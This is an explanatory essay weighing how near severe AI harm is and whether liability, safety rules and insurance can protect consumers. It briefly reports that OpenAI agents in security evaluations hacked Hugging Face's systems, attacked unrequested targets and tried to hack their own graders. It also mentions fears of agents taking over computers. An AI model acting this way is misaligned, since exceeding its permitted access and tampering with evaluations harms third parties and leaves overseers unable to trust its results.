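# How soon AI could cause severe harm to society, and whether regulation can protect consumers

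## The two claims and what each assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing, translating, reading medical scans or finding weaknesses in computer code. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other businesses and public bodies build such models into chatbots, search tools, hiring software and many other products, so people may now encounter AI as customers, employees, patients or targets of fraud.

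Public debate about the dangers of AI tends to treat two questions as one: whether the threat is real and whether regulation can prevent it. Both are in the title of Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, in which scholars at the Washington think tank respond. One popular and reassuring pair of answers is that severe harm to society is a long way off and that regulation will protect ordinary people when it comes.

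The claim about timing concerns the technology and how fast people adopt it, while the claim about protection concerns parliaments, regulators and courts, and whether companies obey them. Neither claim implies the other, because a country can fail to legislate despite thirty years' notice of a danger, or legislate well with only two. They are still somewhat related, since a later danger gives lawmakers more time to act but less reason to hurry.

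### Four positions

How soon AI could cause severe harm and whether regulation can protect people are separate questions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that the danger is close and that regulation can contain it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risks depend on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed. With the right choices, he writes, "we can make them very small" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the laws he wants, including mandatory risk assessments, independent testing with a government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei has a commercial stake in the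 answer because his company sells the technology that these laws would govern.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, is more pessimistic. He thinks governments may regulate AI properly only after a serious incident, such as an attack on the financial system or on power generation, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*. He compares such an incident to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and thinks the next year could be a turning point. But he believes prevention might still work if people put a big effort into it.

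Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, answered Amodei that slowing down is not enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban is also regulation, so both men assume that law can protect people and disagree about which law would. The investor George Soros doubts that any law can. According to Project Syndicate's *The AI Apocalypse?*, he thinks the incentives to cheat are so strong that rules would need worldwide enforcement, which he considers unattainable. That argument would apply equally to a near danger and a distant one.

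The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among those who expect slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that governments "can and must" regulate consequential new uses as these arise. They have less faith in rules that try to anticipate risks before deployment, and prefer resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* summarises a study with a related argument, that AI is a collection of specific applications which laws from copyright to medical regulation already govern.

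The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, comes closest to the remaining position but doesn't fit it well. ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* sorts 28 concerns about AI by the policy each one needs. It recommends AI-specific regulation for four, general regulation for six, and no new policy for five, including mass unemployment. It argues that most proposed rules are unnecessary and would stifle innovation, which is not quite the same as expecting them to fail.

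| | Regulation can protect people | Regulation fails, or comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe harm is near** | Amodei: developers and governments can still choose how large the risk will be. | Hinton, in TechRadar: proper regulation may come only after a serious incident. |
| **Severe harm is distant** | Narayanan and Kapoor, for the Knight First Amendment Institute: large effects take decades, and governments can regulate new uses as they arise. | ITIF (nearest fit): most worries about AI do not call for new AI-specific regulation. |

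The argument that severe harm is far off assumes that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that the slow spread of AI into everyday use by people and organisations (diffusion) therefore also slows the harm. Some recent events don't fit this assumption well. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during OpenAI's own internal security evaluations. Deliberate attacks don't fit well either, because an attack needs only one capable attacker, not many users. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that automated tools for finding software weaknesses tend to favour defenders.

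People who expect harm soon usually start from what AI systems can do. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. To infer early harm from a long time horizon, they must assume that ability on test tasks carries over to the real world, and that someone will misuse an AI system or lose control of it. They need not assume that the system is anything like conscious. Even *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical article in Breakthrough Journal, accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

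### What counts as severe, and what counts as near

Severe societal harm means harm large enough to affect a whole population or its institutions, through deaths, financial loss, lost livelihoods or damage to public services. It need not involve human extinction, and it excludes harm confined to one family, however severe.

Severe harm need not be sudden either. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes societal harms, such as misinformation, as less direct than the failure of a system but farther-reaching. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) draws on an earlier paper, *Beyond the Individual*, which contrasts this kind of harm with an oil leak or a forest fire. Societal harm tends to appear late and build up through repetition, so a society could cross the threshold for severe harm without anyone being able to say when.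 The delay also makes the cause hard to trace.

"Near" is just as ambiguous. It may refer to when the first severe event happens. In a forecast of roughly this sort, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. In ransomware attacks, criminals typically lock a victim's computers and demand payment. Whether such an attack would be severe depends on what it stopped and for how long.

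"Near" may also refer to harm at population scale, when AI has left people across a country lastingly poorer, sicker or less safe. Predictions that AI's effects will take decades are mostly about effects on this scale, and a single disastrous event could happen much sooner.

"Near" may instead refer to the last date at which prevention is still possible. Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, implied something like this on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes him warning that the world is approaching a "dangerous tipping point" as AI advances towards systems that could build themselves without human control. His advisers at the AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, were more guarded. In a letter quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, they believe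 that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, but "remain highly uncertain". In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin treats the deadline as legislative, describing the two years of the incoming US Congress as part of a "crucial window".

The last chance to prevent a harm can come long before the harm itself. How long before depends largely on regulatory lag, the time from the first credible warning of a harm to a binding rule in force against it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a harm will reach population scale in 2045 and that regulatory lag is 15 years. Lawmakers would then have to start acting on a credible warning by 2030. So a person can consistently believe that a harm is distant and that lawmakers must act on it soon.

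### How AI can hurt an ordinary person

Lists of AI harms usually group them by subject. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) uses six categories: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, privacy and surveillance, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. For consumer protection, the injured person's relationship to the AI system matters more, because it largely determines who owes that person anything.

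Product harm is harm that an AI product causes to the person using it. For example, a shopkeeper could be fined for following a city chatbot's advice about local rules. New York City's chatbot made headlines for telling businesses to break the law. Product harm can also be much more serious. Megan Garcia filed a wrongful-death lawsuit after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of a role-playing chatbot, died by suicide. Google and the chatbot's maker, Character.AI, agreed to settle in January 2026.

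Third-party harm is harm from AI that someone other than the victim uses or builds, such as fraud or a cyberattack. A pensioner who cannot reach the state pension website because of an AI-assisted attack has bought no AI product and accepted no terms of service. In late November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down as a precaution after an attack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that payments continued and that the department had found no evidence of data loss. Prime Minister Burnham told MPs that AI had enabled the attack, but Downing Street said only that its speed and nature "suggested" this, and the government named no suspect. Based on what the government has disclosed, the attack inconvenienced many people but fell well short of severe societal harm.

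Patients are third parties too when the AI belongs to the hospital. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Diffuse harm spreads thinly over many people, or works through labour markets or politics, with no single injury to sue over. For example, a translator's clients might leave one by one for cheaper software. Narayanan and Kapoor count translators and copywriters among the few occupations with substantial job losses so far. Curl and Rozenshtein describe algorithmic pricing, in which companies use AI to charge different customers different prices for the same product. Few customers would sue over a slightly higher grocery bill. Sometimes nobody is obviously to blame, either. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, has a category for harm from technology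 with so many scattered creators that no one is uniquely accountable.

### The tools of consumer protection

Most of the regulatory tools are older than AI. The strictest is pre-market approval, which bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. Many countries require this for new medicines. Under safety standards, a company may sell a product without prior permission if it meets stated requirements, such as insulation rules for toasters. An inspector may check the product later or not at all.

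Disclosure rules require companies to tell customers or the authorities something they need to know, such as that a video is synthetic or that hackers have broken in. Disclosure helps only if someone can act on the information. Bans on deceptive practices forbid sellers from misleading people, for example by advertising a chatbot as a qualified therapist.

Liability is the duty, enforced through the courts, to pay for harm after it has happened. Compensation is the money that reaches the injured person, whether from a judgment, a settlement, an insurer or a public fund. Liability can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to take care. But the injured person usually has to show what caused the injury, which can be difficult with AI.

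These tools work best against harm from products, where there is a seller to regulate and a customer to inform. The pensioner never sees a label on the attacker's software and cannot sue an attacker nobody has identified. Her protection depends on rules for organisations she may have no contract with, such as the developer of the attacker's model or the department that runs the website. The translator has even less protection, because nobody deceived her and no product failed. Retraining or income support would help her, but both lie outside consumer protection.

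### Four tests of protection

Anyone who says regulation will protect people assumes that the relevant rule passes four tests. A rule that fails any one of them leaves people exposed.

The claim that regulation can protect consumers assumes that rules take effect in time. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen security rules for essential services and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but Parliament had not yet passed it at the time of the attack on the pensions department. Curl and Rozenshtein count over 1,200 AI bills introduced by American state lawmakers in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, while Stanton describes US legislation as largely stalled. A count of bills is little help in judging timing without knowing which harms the bills address and when they take effect.

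Regulation can protect consumers only if it covers the harm. The British bill extends to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. For government services, ministers have promised an amendment that commits them only to review whether the new rules should apply. Passing the bill a year earlier therefore might not have helped people who rely on the pensions website.

Whether a rule is obeyed depends partly on whom it binds. A regulator can inspect and fine a company with an office and a bank account, but, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a criminal can ignore a licensing requirement. Rules against misuse therefore often have to target the law-abiding firms whose tools or systems criminals exploit.

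A company may follow a rule to the letter and leave its customers no safer. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which judges that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. If a law required those methods, every developer could comply and still not protect consumers adequately. Testing whether a rule reduces harm means comparing the results with what would have happened without it, including the effects of whatever replaced the thing it restricted. For example, Curl and Rozenshtein warn that if lawmakers restrict automated decisions because of bias, the decisions may go back to people, who have biases of their own.

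## The argument from slow adoption, and the trends that test it

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made the most detailed case for expecting slow change. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but argue that people and organisations will need decades to rebuild their work around it.

### From a better model to a changed economy

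They divide a technology's development and adoption into stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model, which learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of writing. Companies then build applications with it. Narayanan gives the example of an AI code editor in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay. People then start using the application, and they and their employers change how they work only later. Progress can be quick at one stage and slow at the next.

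Turning a method into a dependable application is slow when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also relied on repeated improvement, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which they used to improve the software again. The process took over two decades because they could not safely let a half-trained car learn from its crashes. Many other jobs depend on knowledge that employees never wrote down, so a model cannot learn it from documents.

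Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distrust test scores as a guide to how AI will affect an occupation. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly checks legal knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving. Legal strategy is much harder to score because good lawyers disagree about it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

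Finished applications also spread slowly where the stakes are high. The two researchers had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models are harder to check before use, as hospitals discovered after buying Epic's sepsis tool. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. This input made the tool look accurate on old records, but it couldn't warn doctors about sepsis they were already treating.

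They think safety concerns largely explain this caution, and that regulators often enforce it. So the forecast of slow adoption in medicine or insurance depends partly on regulation working. Anyone who cites slow adoption as a reason not to regulate is therefore relying partly on the regulation they propose to remove.

Even outside high-stakes work, organisations take a long time to change. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from installing electric motors until they redesigned their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

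Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an independent commentary, interprets the essay to mean that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. It objects that developers can improve some AI skills, such as programming, entirely in the laboratory. An AI system that became superb at programming might learn other things quickly. The extreme version is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones.

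In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement would not remove the bottlenecks outside the software. Some uses of a more capable model would still have to wait for a clinical trial or a change in the law. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their analysis also excludes military AI, so it gives little reassurance about one fairly obvious route to severe harm.

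### Attackers do not have to wait

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts much of the economic argument, noting that US economic growth was still average three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. But he asks what happens if the comparison with earlier technologies is wrong. He points out that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities may justify extraordinary government restrictions.

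In a May 2026 reply, also published through the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor separate two arguments that readers of the original essay could easily confuse. The first is that how fast AI affects jobs depends on diffusion, and the second is that the damage from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They grant that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

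This concession weakens the case that severe harm is distant. The evidence about factories and hospitals supports a forecast of slow economic change but not of slow misuse, because a criminal gang can use a new model the day it gets access.

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about misuse because of the advantages defenders have. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these tools, but the tools became central to defense, partly because a system's owners can examine it more deeply than outsiders can. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI tools for finding flaws to follow a similar path.

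They have less faith in training models to refuse harmful requests, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the email will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords. They would rather strengthen the email filters and browser protections that protect potential victims.

In the history Narayanan and Kapoor cite, early computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. They accept that AI could upset the balance again, and they single out schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended.

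Defence also depends on adoption in a way that attack does not. An AI tool that finds a flaw protects a hospital only after someone has run the tool, written a fix and installed it. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI for scheduling may well take years to adopt it for security. Slow adoption could therefore protect the jobs of the hospital's clerks but leave its patients exposed to attacks for longer.

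Narayanan and Kapoor favour a policy of resilience. Governments and companies would pay researchers to report flaws in many more kinds of system, and would test hospitals and power grids by attacking them with AI before criminals do. Firms that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders more carefully. These measures would help against any attacker, including one who doesn't use AI.

They contrast this with nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously costly, but at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. They are more open to testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. But they worry that a government determined to keep powerful AI scarce would need ever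 greater control over what people may build and publish.

The weak point in their plan is that it depends on government. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. A person could agree with them about what would work and still expect serious trouble soon because nobody has funded enough of it.

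### The case for faster change

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, arguing that they studied the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

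Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are misleading. Their AI as Normal Technology guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but some used it for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The difference between 76% and 12% is probably due to which doctors the researchers asked and what they counted as use. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment.

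The AI Futures Project's scenario, however, doesn't depend on most people adopting AI. The adopters that matter most are the AI companies themselves, government and the military. An AI company can use its newest model for research immediately because it has no customers to persuade. The group expects this to start a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years of its reply. It agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the loop won't begin at a single moment, but expects AI capabilities to rise extremely steeply.

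In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims that something like this is already under way. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. He also sees a warning in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

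The incident counts against the premise that AI does harm only after people deploy it, because OpenAI was still testing its agents. But Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. His estimate of what a stronger group could do is also a forecast.

People who share Amodei's fears disagree about how much time it would take to reduce the risk. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

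### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of growing AI capability is the time horizon, from the nonprofit METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares how long human experts take on a set of mostly software tasks with how often AI systems succeed at them. A system with a 50% time horizon of three hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert three hours. It should do better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

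The first five rows of the table use figures from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last row comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which reports on METR's update of November 2026.

| Model | Released | Length of task, in skilled-human time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
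| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week (on an enlarged set of tasks) |

Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, which means doubling about every four and a half months. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, though. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If we take the figure for GPT-4 as exact, those limits give doubling times of about five and a half and three and a half months. Growth was fast either way, but the interval is too wide to show whether growth had recently sped up.

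The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find a system's limit, it needs some tasks that the system fails. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached about 16 hours, at the upper limit of what METR could measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

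METR responded with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November. Faisal, citing The Information, gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, from one working week to ten. The rate may not hold, but nothing in the published trend suggests that capability has stalled.

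AI did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train AI partly by rewarding correct answers, and this is easier to do in mathematics and coding than in choosing a research direction. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

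The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. He writes that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. Real work is a better guide to usefulness than a test, but staff may give models harder jobs as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic.

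Whether AI is speeding up AI research is the hardest of these questions to settle. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% improvement in speed took human contributors about $2,500 worth of work. It then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved speed by about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

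Those models are no longer the newest, and a single contest that entrants had already optimised heavily is a narrow test. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted study, released by METR in November, found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Both findings could be right. Researchers may work much faster with an AI assistant that would achieve little alone, because they supply the judgement it lacks. If progress doubled in speed, what used to take a year would take six months. That would leave lawmakers less time, but it would not mean that AI had begun to improve itself unaided.

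These figures don't measure harm. An AI that can do a week's worth of programming might be used to write payroll software or to break into a company's payroll system, and the damage from a break-in depends on how well the target is defended and whether anyone notices in time.

### Many users, few changed workplaces

Consumer use of AI has grown quickly by some measures. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and in August 2024 about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years of going on sale, but they were expensive, whereas a chatbot can be free. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that people used generative AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, with an estimated productivity gain of less than one percentage point.

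The number of users reveals little about what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. "Thinking" models, which reason through a problem before answering, were more capable than the standard ones, but almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Use rose after OpenAI redesigned the product in August 2025 so that GPT-5 switched to a thinking model automatically. These figures are too old to describe use in late 2026, but they show why a large number of users shouldn't be treated as a measure of economic change.

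Organisations have more to do than individuals to adopt AI. A clerk at a law firm can start drafting letters with a chatbot on the day it comes out, but the firm still has to decide who checks the letters and who is responsible if one cites a case that doesn't exist. If the main delay is a six-month wait for a court date, writing letters faster will help the firm finish few cases sooner. In a commentary on stalled AI projects, Fortune (2025) describes companies adding AI to their existing routines without settling who is accountable for its mistakes.

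AI can spread remarkably fast among consumers but slowly through the economy, which helps explain why people disagree so strongly about what they are seeing. In the 1990s, people often had years to get used to the internet before they could afford it at home. Now a new AI feature may reach everyone at once, so people have to decide straight away whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor originally dismissed the feeling of unusual speed as a cognitive bias, but came to think it had a real basis.

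The two speeds matter for different harms. Product harm can grow as fast as consumer use, because a teenager can become attached to a chatbot without any employer or hospital changing how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI companions, and some of the mental health effects of flattering chatbots, surprised most observers. Even if AI changes the economy slowly, it could therefore injure consumers early.

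Harm to workers depends much more on change inside firms, and harm from fraud and cyberattacks may depend on neither that change nor how many people use a product. Even for product harm, more use need not mean more injuries. If the number of people using a chatbot doubled while its maker halved the rate of serious failures, the number of injuries would stay the same. Finding out whether people are being hurt therefore requires counting injuries.

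### What job figures can reveal

The overall US job figures available in May 2026 fit the slow view. Thompson reports that unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and pay were still rising for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still cannot do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision, including translation and customer support.

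Chollet's test is demanding, because an employer can need fewer people without automating a whole job. If AI does a third of a customer support team's work, the manager may be able to run the team with fewer staff, even though every remaining employee is still necessary. The team can also grow, if cheaper support leads the company to offer more of it.

National averages can also hide serious losses in a small group. Suppose that young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI make up 2% of the workforce, and that a tenth of them lose their jobs. Even if none of them found other work, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary fluctuation.

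Young people may also lose opportunities before anyone is dismissed, because a firm that expects AI to do routine work can stop recruiting beginners. A fall in junior hiring might therefore be an earlier sign of trouble than redundancies. But firms also stop hiring when interest rates rise or orders fall. To link the fall to AI, researchers would have to compare junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI with junior hiring in similar jobs that AI barely affects, and check whether a gap opened only after employers began using AI.

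## Theory: when regulation can protect people, and when to act

A gap in junior hiring would be useful evidence that AI was taking work from young people. But by the time researchers could measure it, many employers would have reorganised around AI and might not want to go back. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A government could change a technology's course cheaply while it is new, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. Once millions of people use it, the effects are easier to see, but businesses and habits have grown up around it, so changing course is slow and expensive.

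One response to Collingridge's dilemma is the precautionary principle, which people use in two senses. In the strict sense, nobody may use a new technology until its developers have proved it harmless, a test that cars would have failed. In the much milder sense, which governments agreed to in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

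Collingridge preferred trial and error. He wanted people to introduce technologies in small steps and keep the designs flexible, so that they would discover mistakes while these were still easy to fix. That advice suits technologies whose early mistakes are small and visible, so it suits AI less well if harm builds up unnoticed for years or if the first serious mistake is a disaster.

The dilemma is also worse for some legal tools than for others, because not all of them require officials to foresee the harm.

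### When lawsuits are not enough

Liability needs the least foresight from government, because it leaves companies to look for the dangers themselves. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice between liability and safety rules depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

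Companies usually know more about their own products than officials do, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell considers a regulator who cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones and must set a single standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a firm of average riskiness, so safer firms spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous firms spend too little.

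Sometimes, though, the regulator knows more than the developer. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a foreign group is trying to steal a particular kind of AI model, while the developer underestimates the threat. A safety rule can then correct the developer's mistake.

The ability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit both favour safety rules, as Shavell's model shows. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society does best if the firm minimises

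*x + p(x) × h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a firm that worries only about lawsuits minimises

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*,

where *q* is the probability that the victims sue and *y* is everything the firm owns. It can't pay out more than it owns, so it counts only the smaller of *h* and *y*. If some victims never sue, or the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm spends too little on care. A rule that requires a specific precaution avoids both problems, provided someone enforces it.

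Courts can raise damages to make up for victims who don't sue. If victims sue only one time in four, quadruple damages restore the firm's incentive to prevent harm, by the reasoning in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005). But the firm would then need assets worth four times the harm, so the remedy works for small harms, such as those from a faulty toaster, but not for catastrophes.

Either liability or regulation can cost less to run. Liability costs little until someone gets hurt, whereas inspectors have to check safe products along with dangerous ones. But a lawsuit about a complicated AI model may take lawyers and expert witnesses years of work.

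In Shavell's model, the best policy combines regulation with liability, unless lawsuits give firms very little incentive to reduce risk. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would without liability, and the threat of lawsuits leads riskier firms to exceed it. A government that keeps liability strong can therefore set a lighter rule, which is relevant to the complaint that rules stifle innovation. A law that shielded AI developers from lawsuits once they met a minimum standard would give up that advantage.

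Product harm is the easiest of the three kinds of AI harm to handle through liability, because the customer knows which product he used and who sold it. Customers can also punish a dangerous seller by going elsewhere, but only if they can compare the risks. Shavell shows that if customers knew exactly how risky each product was, liability would add nothing, because a dangerous product would have to sell for less. If they know only the average risk, a firm gains no sales by being safer than its rivals, and without liability it has no financial reason to take care. A parent choosing between companion chatbots, with no figures on how often each one harms its users, is probably closer to the second case, where liability is needed to give firms that reason.

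Market discipline is much weaker when the victim is not a customer. The pensioner who could not reach a government website, for example, had no product to stop buying. Suing is difficult too. Suppose criminals used one of five similar AI models to defraud someone, and nobody can tell which. Courts traditionally make a defendant pay only if it more likely than not caused the loss. Each developer has only a 20% chance of having supplied the model, so none of them has to pay.

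Some courts have instead divided the damages according to each firm's probability of having caused the harm, often estimated from its market share. In the fraud example, each of the five developers would pay 20%. That restores some incentive to take care, but a careful developer with many customers could end up paying for harm caused by a careless one with few. The court would also have to decide whether the criminals would have succeeded without AI.

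Liability works least well when harm is spread across many people. Shavell expected dispersed and untraceable harm not to reach the courts, and gave health and environmental risks as examples. A safety rule removes the need for a lawsuit, but only if the regulator can specify what to forbid.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

Suppose an AI developer has assets of $10 billion and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, perhaps by enabling an attack on the banking system. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a precaution that removes the risk for $0.3 billion is well worth its cost to society.

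The developer cannot lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its expected payment is 1% of that, or $0.1 billion. If it considers only its finances, it will not spend $0.3 billion on the precaution to save $0.1 billion. Stricter liability would not change this decision, because no court can collect money that a company doesn't have. A rule requiring the precaution would change it, as long as the regulator knew that the precaution existed.

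The developer has little reason to insure itself voluntarily. A fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion, and 90% of it would pay for harm that the developer could not pay for itself. The government could make insurance compulsory, but whether that prevents harm depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the developer is. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* compares insurers who can observe this with insurers who cannot.

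If the insurer can check that the developer has taken the precaution, it can cut the premium from $1 billion to almost nothing. The developer will then be willing to spend $0.3 billion on the precaution. In this example, the policy doesn't need to cover the full $100 billion to have this effect. With a little over $20 billion of cover, the premium saving and the reduced risk to the developer's own $10 billion would together be worth more than $0.3 billion. But if the precaution failed, the victims would still be about $70 billion short.

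If the insurer cannot check what precautions the developer takes, full cover gives the developer no reason to spend anything on care, because the premium is $1 billion either way. Suppose an equally effective precaution cost only $0.05 billion. An uninsured developer would buy it to protect its own assets, but a fully insured one would not. Full cover would therefore make harm more likely, although victims would be more likely to receive compensation.

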